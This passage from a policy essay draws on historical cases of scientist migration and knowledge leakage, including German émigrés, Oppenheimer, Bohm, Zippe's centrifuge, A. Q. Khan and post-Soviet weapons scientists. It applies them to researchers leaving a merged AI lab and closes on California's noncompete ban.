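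The effect also built up slowly, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s. The 47 people who shared patents with émigrés show the same pattern. They had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterward. They produced most of the later patents without an émigré co-inventor, and 469 of those were purely in émigré fields.

All this looks more like teaching than the transfer of secrets. However, patents can't show how much of what a student learned was German knowledge from before 1933 and how much the émigré worked out after arriving. They also can't show when American chemists would have developed the same knowledge without the émigrés, which is needed to calculate the marginal leakage.

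Americans had the money and laboratories to gain more from émigré scientists than they did, but some employers would not hire them. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish. American universities accepted émigré biochemists and physical chemists but mostly kept out organic chemists.

### What happened to the departments they left

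Waldinger compared German departments that lost many scientists with departments that lost none, and found that the scientists who stayed did not publish less because of the losses. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012), the published version of the study, adds that even very high-quality scientists had no effect on the output of colleagues in their own department.

In the 2009 version, however, a physicist who lost a co-author of average quality became about 13 percent less productive, and a chemist about 16.5 percent less. This happened only to scientists who had collaborated with the lost co-author within the previous four years. The two findings are consistent because German scientists seldom wrote papers with colleagues at their own university. Only about 4 percent of physics papers in top journals had co-authors on the staff of the same university.

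AI researchers work in large teams, mostly inside one company, so the result for co-authors is probably the better guide to what a lab would lose. A merged lab could lose output from the people who stayed as well as from those who left.

The German departments did decline over time. Waldinger (2010) used the dismissal of mathematics professors to study how university quality affects doctoral students, and found that students who lost their professors went on to do worse. Moser and colleagues also cite later work by Waldinger in which departments with dismissals had large and lasting falls in output because their later hires were weaker.

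In a footnote, Waldinger says careful quantitative studies find that the German dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift in the leadership of world science from Germany to the United States. Popular histories often credit the dismissals with causing that shift.

### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and afterward became the leading scientific adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program. In the 1930s he had belonged to several organizations close to the Communist Party, and his wife and brother had been members of the party. Army security officers knew this in 1943, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, ordered them to clear Oppenheimer because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

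By 1954 the United States had many other experts on nuclear weapons, and Oppenheimer had made enemies. In 1949 he had advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, also resented Oppenheimer for humiliating him at a congressional hearing. When Oppenheimer refused to give up his clearance, the commission held a hearing before a three-member panel from 12 April to 6 May 1954.

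Much of the questioning concerned a conversation in early 1943 in which a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told Oppenheimer that a scientist they knew could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the conversation and then gave security officers a partly invented story. The panel also examined his advice on the hydrogen bomb. It found him loyal and discreet with secrets but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission revoked it the day before his consulting contract expired. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision, calling the process flawed.

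Oppenheimer knew far more about nuclear weapons than Qian knew about missiles, but he stayed in the United States. He kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, one of the most desirable jobs in physics. George Kennan, a former diplomat who also worked there, later recalled suggesting that he move abroad, where many universities would have welcomed him. Oppenheimer answered that he loved his country. He took no secrets abroad, but the government gave up his advice.

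The hearing may also have made other scientists less willing to work for the government or to disagree with it. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, and many physicists shunned Teller for testifying against Oppenheimer. But there was no mass resignation, and the weapons program continued. Several of Oppenheimer's most prominent defenders kept serving the government. Von Neumann and Bethe both testified for him; von Neumann joined the Atomic Energy Commission the next year, and Bethe later sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee. If the hearing did discourage people, they were probably younger scientists who never applied, and they are hard to count.

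### David Bohm in Brazil, Israel and Britain

David Bohm, one of Oppenheimer's doctoral students at Berkeley, had much less protection. He had briefly been a communist during the war, and the Army refused to let him work at Los Alamos. His thesis calculations were useful to the bomb project, so the Army classified them. Because Bohm had no clearance, he could not write up his own work. Berkeley gave him the doctorate after Oppenheimer vouched for the work.

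In 1949 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected communists, called Bohm to testify. By then he was an assistant professor at Princeton. He refused to answer, and a grand jury indicted him for contempt of Congress. A court acquitted him in 1951, but Princeton had suspended him and let his contract run out. Albert Einstein and Oppenheimer recommended him to the University of São Paulo, and he moved to Brazil that autumn.

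American officials there soon took his passport and told him he could have it back only to return home. Bohm wanted to travel to meet other physicists, so he became a Brazilian citizen and lost his American citizenship. In 1955 he moved to the Technion, a technical university in Haifa, Israel. Two years later he went to Bristol, and in 1961 to Birkbeck College in London, where he stayed for the rest of his career. American officials had made a temporary absence permanent, as German officials had in 1933.

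Bohm still remembered his classified calculations when he moved to São Paulo, but they were eight years old and he had no use for them there. The United States lost an outstanding teacher, but no rival gained a weapon from his departure. He worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics and published his research openly. At the Technion he took on a student, Yakir Aharonov, who followed him to Bristol. In 1959 they predicted that a magnetic field can affect electrons that never pass through it, a result now known as the Aharonov–Bohm effect. Physicists in every country could read about it, including those in the United States.

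### Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr in the Soviet Union

Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant were American electrical engineers who worked on military radar during the Second World War. They were also communists and belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. The Army fired Barr when it discovered he was a communist, but he then found a job at Western Electric, a private contractor, where he worked on a radar bombsight that was even more secret. Together, they gave Soviet intelligence more than 9,000 pages of documents on over 100 weapons systems.

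Barr lost another job in 1947, at the Sperry Gyroscope Company, after the Air Force refused him a clearance. He moved to Europe, where he studied engineering in Sweden and music in Paris. Barr fled to Czechoslovakia the day after the FBI arrested a member of the ring in June 1950. Sarant, who had been working in a physics laboratory at Cornell, escaped through Mexico that summer after the FBI questioned him. Polish and Soviet intelligence officers hid him, got him to Warsaw and eventually reunited him with Barr. Both men received new names and invented pasts.

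They first led a team in Prague that designed the Soviet bloc's first automated anti-aircraft weapon, which stayed in use, with small changes, into the 1980s. In 1956 they moved to Leningrad to run a military electronics institute. Three years later they had a working prototype of the UM-1, a computer built from transistors and other standard parts. It fit on a kitchen table and used about as much power as a light bulb. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev toured the institute in 1962, they persuaded him to back a new city for microelectronics. This became Zelenograd, outside Moscow, where Sarant had authority over more than 20,000 scientists and engineers.

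The documents they stole can explain only some of this. Rosenberg's ring had passed on the design of the SCR-584, a radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns, so stolen plans may well have helped with the weapon in Prague. But by the time Bell Laboratories announced the transistor in 1948, Barr had lost his last secret job and Sarant had left military radar for Cornell. So the UM-1 must have come mainly from their training, their experience of American engineering, published Western work and what their Soviet team knew. The prototype came nine years after their escape.

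Barr and Sarant did a lot to win political support for Soviet microelectronics, and some accounts call them its founders. But the Soviet Union already had computer engineers. Sergei Lebedev had a computer running in Kyiv by 1951, before either American had worked on one. Without them, the Soviet Union would still have built military computers and a chip industry, perhaps a few years later and with less attention to small size. Soviet chips stayed behind American ones despite their help.

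Their influence also depended on Khrushchev. After his rivals removed him in 1964, Barr and Sarant lost their positions at Zelenograd. They kept working on military projects, including a computer called Uzel, which was still running on Russian, Chinese, Indian and Iranian submarines in 2007.

### Why so few Americans joined a rival

Bohm was one of about a dozen young theoretical physicists with close ties to Oppenheimer who came under suspicion. Bernard Peters also left the United States and worked in India, then Denmark. Ross Lomanitz stayed and took jobs as a laborer. Oppenheimer's brother Frank lost his university post, could not find work in physics for ten years, and raised cattle in Colorado. So losing a civilian career was not enough to make people move to the Soviet Union, even people the government suspected of sympathizing with it.

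Loyalty was probably part of the reason. Barr and Sarant had sided with the Soviet Union while they still had good jobs at home, and by 1950 they were fleeing to avoid prison. Being denied a clearance helped push Barr out of the country, but his years of spying gave him somewhere to go and an organization that would get him there. Frank Oppenheimer and Lomanitz had no such arrangement. The State Department also refused passports to many suspected communists until the Supreme Court stopped it in 1958, so it's hard to know how many others would have left if they could have.

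The resources a host country offered had more effect on what scientists achieved than on whether they left. Bohm went to Brazil because it had a job for him, and he did theoretical work there that needed almost no equipment. Barr and Sarant were given an institute and then much of a city. Frisch and Bethe had the Manhattan Project's money and factories.

For AI labs, the German figure of 74 percent emigrating within six years is best read as an upper limit, because Jewish academics had lost all prospect of a career at home and were in growing physical danger. Researchers who refused to join a merged AI lab could still work at a university or an ordinary software company, so their position would be closer to Oppenheimer's in Princeton. The German case would become more relevant if the merged lab refused whole categories of staff, such as foreign citizens. It would then push out people who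 had wanted to stay, all at once, and recruiters abroad would know whom to contact.

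## Gernot Zippe and the uranium centrifuge

Gernot Zippe was an Austrian engineer who helped develop the gas centrifuge while the Soviet Union held him after the Second World War. The machine enriches uranium for power stations and, at higher concentrations, for nuclear weapons. The Soviets let Zippe go in 1956, and between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the centrifuge at the University of Virginia without his notes. He brought a specific design with him, whereas the scientists who fled Germany in the 1930s mostly brought training and general skill. The American government then tried to make centrifuge work secret, but European companies developed the centrifuge anyway, and in the 1970s a Pakistani metallurgist, A. Q. Khan, took their designs to Pakistan.

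### Ten years in the Soviet Union

Zippe spent the war as a flight instructor and a researcher on radar and propellers for the German air force. He had never worked on a centrifuge when Soviet forces captured him in 1945. The next summer, officials moved him from a prison camp to an institute on the Black Sea, where the German physicist Max Steenbeck was starting a centrifuge group. According to Oleynikov's (2000) history of the German scientists in the Soviet atomic program, the group had more than 60 staff. Steenbeck worked out the theory and Zippe ran the experiments.

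In March 1948 Steenbeck returned from Moscow with a warning that the project would end unless the group showed success by April. They did so with ten days to spare. In 1952 the work moved to a factory in Leningrad, where Zippe spent two more years experimenting with Soviet engineers. Broad, who interviewed Zippe for *Who Invented the Centrifuge?* (2004), described slow progress over years of tinkering, with no single breakthrough.

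One of the Leningrad engineers, Sinjov, later wrote that the German design had been impractical and that his own team made the remaining improvements. He accused Zippe of taking the credit. If Sinjov was right, some of what Zippe took to the West was other people's work, which he knew only because he was there when they did it.

The Soviets tried to let the Germans' knowledge go out of date before sending them home, as the United States had with Qian. A CIA report from the time describes a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years for the first group to return. Zippe spent two years in a transition camp in Kyiv. But knowledge goes out of date only if other people make progress in the meantime, and when Zippe attended a centrifuge conference in 1957, he realized that the rest of the world was still far behind his old group.

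The Soviets may not have minded much. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarizes a history by R. Scott Kemp, an American nuclear policy scholar, in which the Soviets released Zippe and his colleagues early, and paid him, in return for help selling centrifuges in Europe. Oleynikov adds that a senior Soviet nuclear official agreed to Zippe's patent application. According to Sinjov, the Soviets did not protest because doing so would have revealed how advanced their program was.

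### Rebuilding the machine in Virginia

The Atomic Energy Commission brought Zippe to Washington in early 1957 to describe the Soviet work and recruited him in 1958 to reproduce it, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). He went to the laboratory of Jesse Beams, who had led the Manhattan Project's centrifuge research. In 1941 the project had given centrifuges nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, a rival enrichment method, but it dropped them in 1944 because they kept breaking down.

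The Soviets had kept Zippe's notes, so he built the Virginia machine "largely from memory", as the Nuclear Museum puts it. He had to have the parts made again and repeat the tests, but he could skip the search for an approach that worked, which had occupied Steenbeck's large group and then the Leningrad engineers for about eight years. Zippe needed about two years in a small laboratory, and by July 1959 he was publishing detailed progress reports. He did have government money, a university workshop, and colleagues who had studied fast-spinning machines for decades.

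Zippe probably saved the United States several years. Wellerstein reports Kemp's finding that the Soviet group's improvements were modest and relied on engineering ideas mostly from around 1900. Beams could have found the improvements during the war but didn't, and after that failure few Americans were looking. American work resumed only in 1955, according to a Wilson Center summary of a talk by the centrifuge expert Houston Wood. The time saved had little military value because the country already had large diffusion plants.

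The commission then paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, which ran its Oak Ridge laboratory, to develop the design further. According to Kemp, a team of no more than 15 people took 15 months to learn how to make every component and run a set of linked centrifuges. Zippe had given them a good single machine, but they had to work out for themselves how to link several together. As far as Union Carbide knew in early 1960, nobody had yet done this.

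American officials tried to hire Zippe for their own program, but he turned them down and went back to work for German companies.

### The American attempt at secrecy

The United States had tried to stop the spread of centrifuges once before. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn from Wilhelm Groth, a physicist who had worked on centrifuges during World War II. Brazil also applied to buy three of the machines. Burr (2015) found in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* that the occupation authorities refused the sale at American urging. Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, once West Germany could make its own decisions.

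Brazil gained little from the machines. At a closed hearing in 1960, Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil was really incapable of reproducing machines it had bought. The Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification said it was, because the Brazilians lacked the knowledge.

By then Zippe's results had helped convince the commission that centrifuges could spread nuclear weapons. In July 1960 American officials visited West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to ask for secrecy. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch program, told them the Germans had already published a great deal but had not released their practical know-how, which might be the key to restricting the technology. Groth, visiting Washington that September, thought it was a "bit late" for state secrecy.

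Someone leaked the talks to a trade newsletter, and on 11 October the New York Times and the Washington Post put the story on their front pages. The attempt at secrecy thus drew public attention to a possible cheaper way to make bomb material. The West German government classified new work anyway, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. John McCone, the commission's chairman, had doubted that anyone could control the secret but thought it "worth trying".

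The agreement covered future improvements, since nobody could withdraw the reports already published. Wellerstein points out that the key advances had come from non-Americans working outside the United States. The Americans guarded their own later work closely. Burr gives two figures, 495 and 600, for the number of Americans cleared to see centrifuge information by the end of 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

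In 1964 Union Carbide estimated how long different countries would need to build a centrifuge plant, with and without knowledge of American work. The National Security Archive gives these figures (the example countries come from the company's 1960 report):

| Type of country | On its own | With knowledge of American work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 8 years | 5 years |
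| Some industry, such as Israel or Brazil | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt | Could not do it | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The gap of two or three years in the first two rows is a rare official estimate of how much time leaked knowledge would save. It was only a forecast, but it suggests that inside knowledge would shorten the work by less than half. Countries with little industry would need much more than knowledge.

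### From European industry to A. Q. Khan

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to build centrifuge plants together, and their joint company became Urenco. British engineers had already spent several years exchanging ideas with American engineers in person. Krige (2012), in *Hybrid knowledge*, argues that these exchanges made the British and American contributions hard to separate, and that the two governments disputed whose knowledge it was. A former employer of AI researchers could have the same trouble proving which ideas were its own.

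Schrafstetter and Twigge (2002) show in *Spinning into Europe* that Britain limited the centrifuge partnership to the Dutch and the West Germans partly to weaken France's leading role in Europe. Zippe consulted for Urenco until he retired in 1990. More than ten years passed between his Virginia machine and industrial production in Europe, even though three governments were paying for the work.

Khan got access to this technology through an ordinary job. He had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium, and in 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He translated technical documents and visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. His employer became suspicious and moved him away from centrifuge work in the autumn of 1975,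 but he still left for Pakistan that December with copies of designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

Khan had spent less than four years near centrifuges, in a supporting role, so he needed the papers much more than Zippe had. He also needed the suppliers, and the list of them let Pakistan buy precision parts that its own industry could not make. Burr writes that espionage alone could not have given Pakistan a nuclear capability, and that Khan and his associates used secret purchasing networks to get equipment. Many of the items also had civilian uses, and European companies were willing to sell them. The United States and its allies tried to slow the program, but the National Security Archive judges that their efforts were half-hearted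 because they had other Cold War priorities.

Pakistan was enriching small amounts of uranium by 1978 and could make weapons-grade material by about 1983, seven or eight years after Khan's return. This was close to Union Carbide's forecast for a country with some industry and inside knowledge. Pakistan had started a centrifuge project before he came back and had other sources of information, so it might well have succeeded without him. But it would have taken longer, probably by several years, because it would have had to find its own suppliers as well as a design.

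Khan's organization later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya bought equipment for a large plant but gave up its program in 2003 without running such a plant. Iran received its first designs in 1987 and did not begin enriching uranium at its main plant until 2006. Historians disagree about whether Khan gave Iran a head start. Burr cites Kemp's view that Iran could have done better with the simpler kind of machine that Zippe had built in Virginia. If Kemp is right, the stolen design may have delayed Iran by committing it to a more difficult machine.

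### Can a small team manage without the experts?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, as building lasers did in Collins's study. If all design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. The documents would survive, but a later team would have to redo much of the work.

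MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from Los Alamos. In a summary for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who described learning from experienced colleagues over years, and looked at how slowly other countries followed. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 but did not test a copy until 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952.

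The slow followers are the weakest part of this evidence because they lacked more than know-how, and a program waiting for uranium will be slow however good its designers are. Oleynikov stresses that the Soviet Union lacked uranium, instruments and even basic electronic parts, and estimates that German resources saved it up to five years.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about centrifuges, arguing that almost any state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. He draws on the history of centrifuge programs in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies that reached similar conclusions. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp as saying that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply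 one bomb a year. Kemp concludes that governments should work on countries' motives for wanting weapons, since controls on technology will not be enough.

Zippe's story supports Kemp's view on the size of the team but fits less well with his view on outside help. The 15 people at Union Carbide succeeded quickly, but they had Zippe's results to build on. Beams failed during the war despite having plenty of money and access to the same old engineering ideas. Zippe had also made much of his tacit knowledge explicit in the unclassified Virginia reports. Programs that started after 1960 could read them, so even a country that never hired a foreign expert may have benefited from one.

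The two arguments can both be right because practice is much easier in one field than in the other. A small team can build a centrifuge, watch it fail and build another, and so learn the skills that documents leave out. Weapons designers can seldom test a complete bomb, and each test uses up scarce material. Losing experienced people therefore does more damage in weapons design, where their successors have few chances to learn from mistakes.

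One person can bring a country the design of a machine that a workshop can build and test, or knowledge of which approaches fail and which companies make good parts, but cannot bring the factories. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* says that a country needs physicists and chemists to make a bomb, along with processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Pakistan could supply or buy these things, but Libya could not assemble them.

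In AI, a training method that a few people can test on a small model would spread much as Zippe's centrifuge did. Running a frontier training job is closer to running an enrichment plant, though this comparison doesn't settle whether a shortage of chips would stop a small team. Zippe's case also suggests that publication can matter more than where a researcher goes to work. A researcher who left a merged lab and posted a working method online would help every group able to test it, including groups that could never have hired that researcher.

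## Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, tens of thousands of its weapons scientists lost most of their income. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea, so they paid the scientists to do civilian research at home. The mass departure that newspapers had predicted did not happen, and only a few cases of scientists helping foreign weapons programs have come to light. The payments probably kept some people from looking for work abroad, but most of the scientists had stayed in Russia even before the money arrived.

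### How far pay fell and how many people it affected

Russian state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at an American weapons laboratory. By 1992 senior scientists were earning less than $50 a month, according to *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000). Vladimir Nechai, the director of a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, killed himself in October 1996, when his staff had gone five months without pay. He left a note that gave shame as part of the reason. When his staff were paid, their wages averaged about $30 a month, according to *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011).

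Nobody knew how many of these people posed a proliferation risk. In the early 1990s, officials in Washington commonly worried about 500 scientists who could each lead a weapons program: 200 nuclear, 200 rocket, and 100 chemical and biological scientists. Schweitzer thought this number was far too low. He argued that most countries that wanted such weapons already had program leaders and were looking for specialists, engineers and technicians with practical experience. He put the number at about 60,000, out of nearly a million people who had once worked on Soviet weapons of mass destruction and missiles. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) were also concerned about retirees and about administrative and support staff.

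Schweitzer had been executive director of the main program that paid these scientists, so he had some reason to count broadly. But Zippe's case supports his reasoning, since Zippe ran experiments in a centrifuge group that someone else led.

### Where the scientists went

Most of those who gave up research stayed in Russia. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) gives Russian figures showing that slightly over 2,000 people a year emigrated from the science sector between 1990 and 1993, or about 8,000 in all. Employment in Russian research institutes fell from nearly a million in 1991 to between 650,000 and 750,000 in 1994. The periods don't match exactly, but emigrants were probably only about 3 percent of those who left the institutes.

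The others retired or found different work at home. Many younger scientists went into business, and some physicists were ready to repair video recorders for a living. Institute directors told the council's committee that they had lost many of their best people this way. The committee concluded that these moves hurt Russian science more than emigration did. The moves also made leakage less likely, because a physicist who became a trader no longer used what he knew about weapons.

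The emigration figures leave out people who worked abroad temporarily. Schweitzer cited a count of 4,084 Russian researchers on foreign assignments of more than three months in 1996, and guessed that several hundred were in countries whose activities worried the West. He thought sensitive information was more likely to get out on short, officially approved trips than through emigration.

### The International Science and Technology Center

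The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister center in Kyiv followed a year later. Teams of scientists proposed civilian projects, such as developing a cancer drug or making reactors safer. Their own government had to approve each proposal and certify the team's weapons experience before the funding governments reviewed it. American officials checked its scientific merit, looked for possible military uses, and preferred teams in which at least half the members were senior weapons scientists. Before one meeting in 2001, they found that 92 of 148 proposals met their criteria, but they could afford to fund only 31.

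The centers paid scientists directly, through their personal bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4 a day, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. Between 1994 and March 2001, the two centers received $328.5 million for projects. The United States gave $159.3 million of this, the European Union $104.6 million and Japan $37.1 million, and other countries and private companies gave smaller sums.

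By then the centers had employed about 21,000 senior scientists. Center officials estimated that there had been between 30,000 and 75,000 in the Soviet Union, so the program had reached between 28 and 70 percent of them. Most worked on the projects only part-time. In 2000, three quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent 100 days or less on them.

A senior scientist who worked the maximum 220 days at $22 a day would earn $4,840 a year from the ISTC. Iran reportedly offered some biologists up to $5,000 a month. The ISTC could not outbid a determined foreign government, but it could pay people enough to live on without leaving home.

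The timing also limits how much credit the program deserves. The ISTC paid for no projects until 1994, yet there was no mass exodus in 1992 or 1993, when pay had already collapsed. Schweitzer mentions scientists' loyalty to Russia and their institutes, and says most expected the crisis to last only a few years. By 1999 many had given up that hope, so the grants may have mattered more in the later 1990s than at the start.

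### Ball and Gerber's survey

For a decade, the governments funding the grants had little evidence that they changed any scientist's mind. To find out, Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied unsuccessfully, and 38 percent had never applied.

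The survey asked Russian scientists whether they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field, and about 21 percent said they would. The share was 12 percent among scientists with Western grants and 25 percent among the rest. Two groups of equal size would average 18.5 percent, so the overall figure probably comes from a slightly different count. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing as the rest. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and 61 percent said that Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with nonmilitary uses.

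Ball told her audience that "the programs work". Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 percentage points between two groups of about 300 people. But scientists did not receive grants at random. Those who won them may have been more capable and better connected in the West, and so less interested in Iran to begin with. The way the programs chose scientists could also produce the gap. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* describes how American programs came to measure success by the number of scientists they involved. This led them toward younger experts who expected to keep their jobs in Russian weapons institutes and were never likely to leave.

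Two comparisons could help separate the effect of Western grants from differences between the scientists who received them and those who did not. Ball and Gerber found that scientists with Western grants were less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. This suggests that skill at winning grants does not explain the whole gap, though winning a Western grant also requires foreign contacts and often English. Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants for Western grants would be a better test, since both groups wanted the money. But the survey included only about 70 unsuccessful applicants, so it could have detected only a gap of more than about ten points.

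The survey's sample and funding raise further doubts. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused the researchers access to its institutes, so the survey left out the people at the center of the nuclear weapons program. The State Department paid for the survey through the office that managed American participation in the science centers, so scientists who knew this and depended on Western grants had a reason to give a reassuring answer. A White House assessment later cited the survey as evidence for the science center program.

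Saying yes to the question was also much easier than moving. Twenty-one percent of Schweitzer's 60,000 specialists would be 12,600 people, many times more than anyone has reported leaving for these countries. Respondents could say yes without having a real offer, uprooting their families or getting past the Russian security services. They could also have been imagining civilian work. The answers are therefore more useful for comparing groups than for predicting departures. On that reading, the grants probably made scientists less interested in going to these countries, but by less than 13 points.

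### Iranian approaches and other recruitment

The best-known reports concern Iran and biological weapons. *Iranians, Bioweapons in Mind, Lure Needy Ex-Soviet Scientists* (Miller and Broad, December 1998) reported that Iranian officials had approached dozens of former Soviet germ-weapons scientists and recruited some of them. Its sources were Russian scientists and American officials. Schweitzer, who visited the same institutes at the time, wrote that two of the people interviewed knew of about half a dozen colleagues who had traveled to Iran, but he found the details vague. Acquaintances in Tehran told him that Washington was paranoid, but also that Iran had a right to defend itself.

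American auditors heard similar accounts a year later. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) cites State and Defense department officials as saying that Iran and other countries had stepped up their efforts since 1997 and sought expertise and materials from at least 15 institutes. The auditors visited six institutes, where senior scientists earned $40 to $80 a month. Officials at three of them said they had turned down questionable offers because they had promised to do so in return for American money. None knew of a colleague who had moved to a country of concern. These officials had a strong incentive to say this to the government funding them, but the State and Defense departments also said they had classified evidence that the grants had discouraged cooperation with Iran.

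Recruiters from other countries were active too. In 1993 Schweitzer found a leaflet from a Hong Kong company that claimed to have files on hundreds of former Soviet experts in rockets, missiles and nuclear weapons, all willing to work abroad for reasonable pay. Six years later he still did not know whether anyone had hired them. Chinese aerospace organizations also reportedly recruited retired weapons scientists in the Urals.

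A more specific nuclear case emerged in 2011, when the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign weapons expert had helped Iran while working there from about 1996 to 2002. Journalists identified him as a former Soviet scientist, and he reportedly said he thought the work was civilian. One such person could matter more than hundreds of emigrants, yet he would barely show up in emigration statistics. But the public accounts don't establish how much sooner Iran gained any capability because of him or the biologists, so nobody can calculate the marginal leakage.

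Western countries received far more of these scientists than Iran did. Officials at the six biological institutes said that most of the scientific staff who left had gone to the United States or Europe. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how senior Soviet bioweapons scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 revealed the full size of the secret program to the West. The program's former deputy chief settled in Virginia and advised American officials. Some Russians complained that the ISTC itself let foreigners take their country's best ideas and people.

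### Did the grants subsidize weapons work?

Critics in Congress argued that the money helped the Russian military. The grants did not require scientists to stop working on weapons. A scientist could spend four months of the year on a cancer drug and the rest on a warhead, and the centers had no right to inspect the weapons work. Grants also helped institutes keep staff they could not otherwise afford. The ISTC provided 10 to 50 percent of the budget at some institutes. At Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, it supported about 1,200 scientists for half their time.

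ISTC officials replied that their aim was to give scientists other work so that hostile countries could not tempt them, not to stop all weapons research in Russia. The National Research Council committee found no evidence that the grants had paid for military projects, and thought part-time support was useful because it encouraged openness. The officials' reply is good if the aim is only to prevent leakage, since a scientist who still designs warheads for Russia has not taken that work to Iran. It is weaker if the aim is also to reduce Russia's weapons, because money for one part of an institute frees money for another.

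The criticism grew stronger as the Russian economy recovered. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined a parallel program that the US Energy Department had started in 1994. In a sample of 97 projects, more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists paid had never claimed weapons experience, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff. A senior Russian official told the auditors that his country's scientists no longer posed a risk. By 2008 the United States had spent more than $1.2 billion on all such programs. Weiner concludes that they supported some scientists through the worst years but created few lasting civilian jobs.

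### Paying AI researchers to stay

The Soviet scientists were poor, and few employers wanted their particular skills, so a few thousand dollars a year could affect their decisions. Leading AI researchers are rich and have many offers. A government would have to spend far more on each of them, and someone who left a merged lab on principle might refuse any amount.

Russian physicists who went into business mostly stopped using their weapons knowledge, but an AI researcher who takes an ordinary job, such as one at a software startup, may keep using the same methods. Keeping people in the country would therefore prevent less leakage among AI researchers than it did among Russian weapons scientists.

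Some of what the ISTC offered besides money might still appeal to AI researchers. The National Research Council committee thought interesting work and international recognition made scientists less demoralized, and so harder to lure away. The grants also let them stay where they were. A government that merged its AI labs could likewise fund research at its own country's universities by people who refused to join. It would have to decide how much computing power to give them and whether to monitor their other work, which the ISTC had no right to do.

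## California's ban on noncompete agreements

A government that can't pay AI researchers enough to stay might try to keep them from working for anyone else. Private employers do this with noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining or founding a rival for a period after they leave. Most American states enforce reasonable noncompetes, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), but California has banned them since 1872. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, which means many frontier researchers can resign and immediately join a competitor. Their former employer can act against anyone who copied files, but it can do much less about what people remember and nothing about their skill.

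### Section 16600 and Edwards v. Arthur Andersen

Under section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, a contract is void to the extent that it restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Some federal courts read this loosely and enforced noncompetes that closed off only a small part of the market, until the California Supreme Court rejected that interpretation in Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008).

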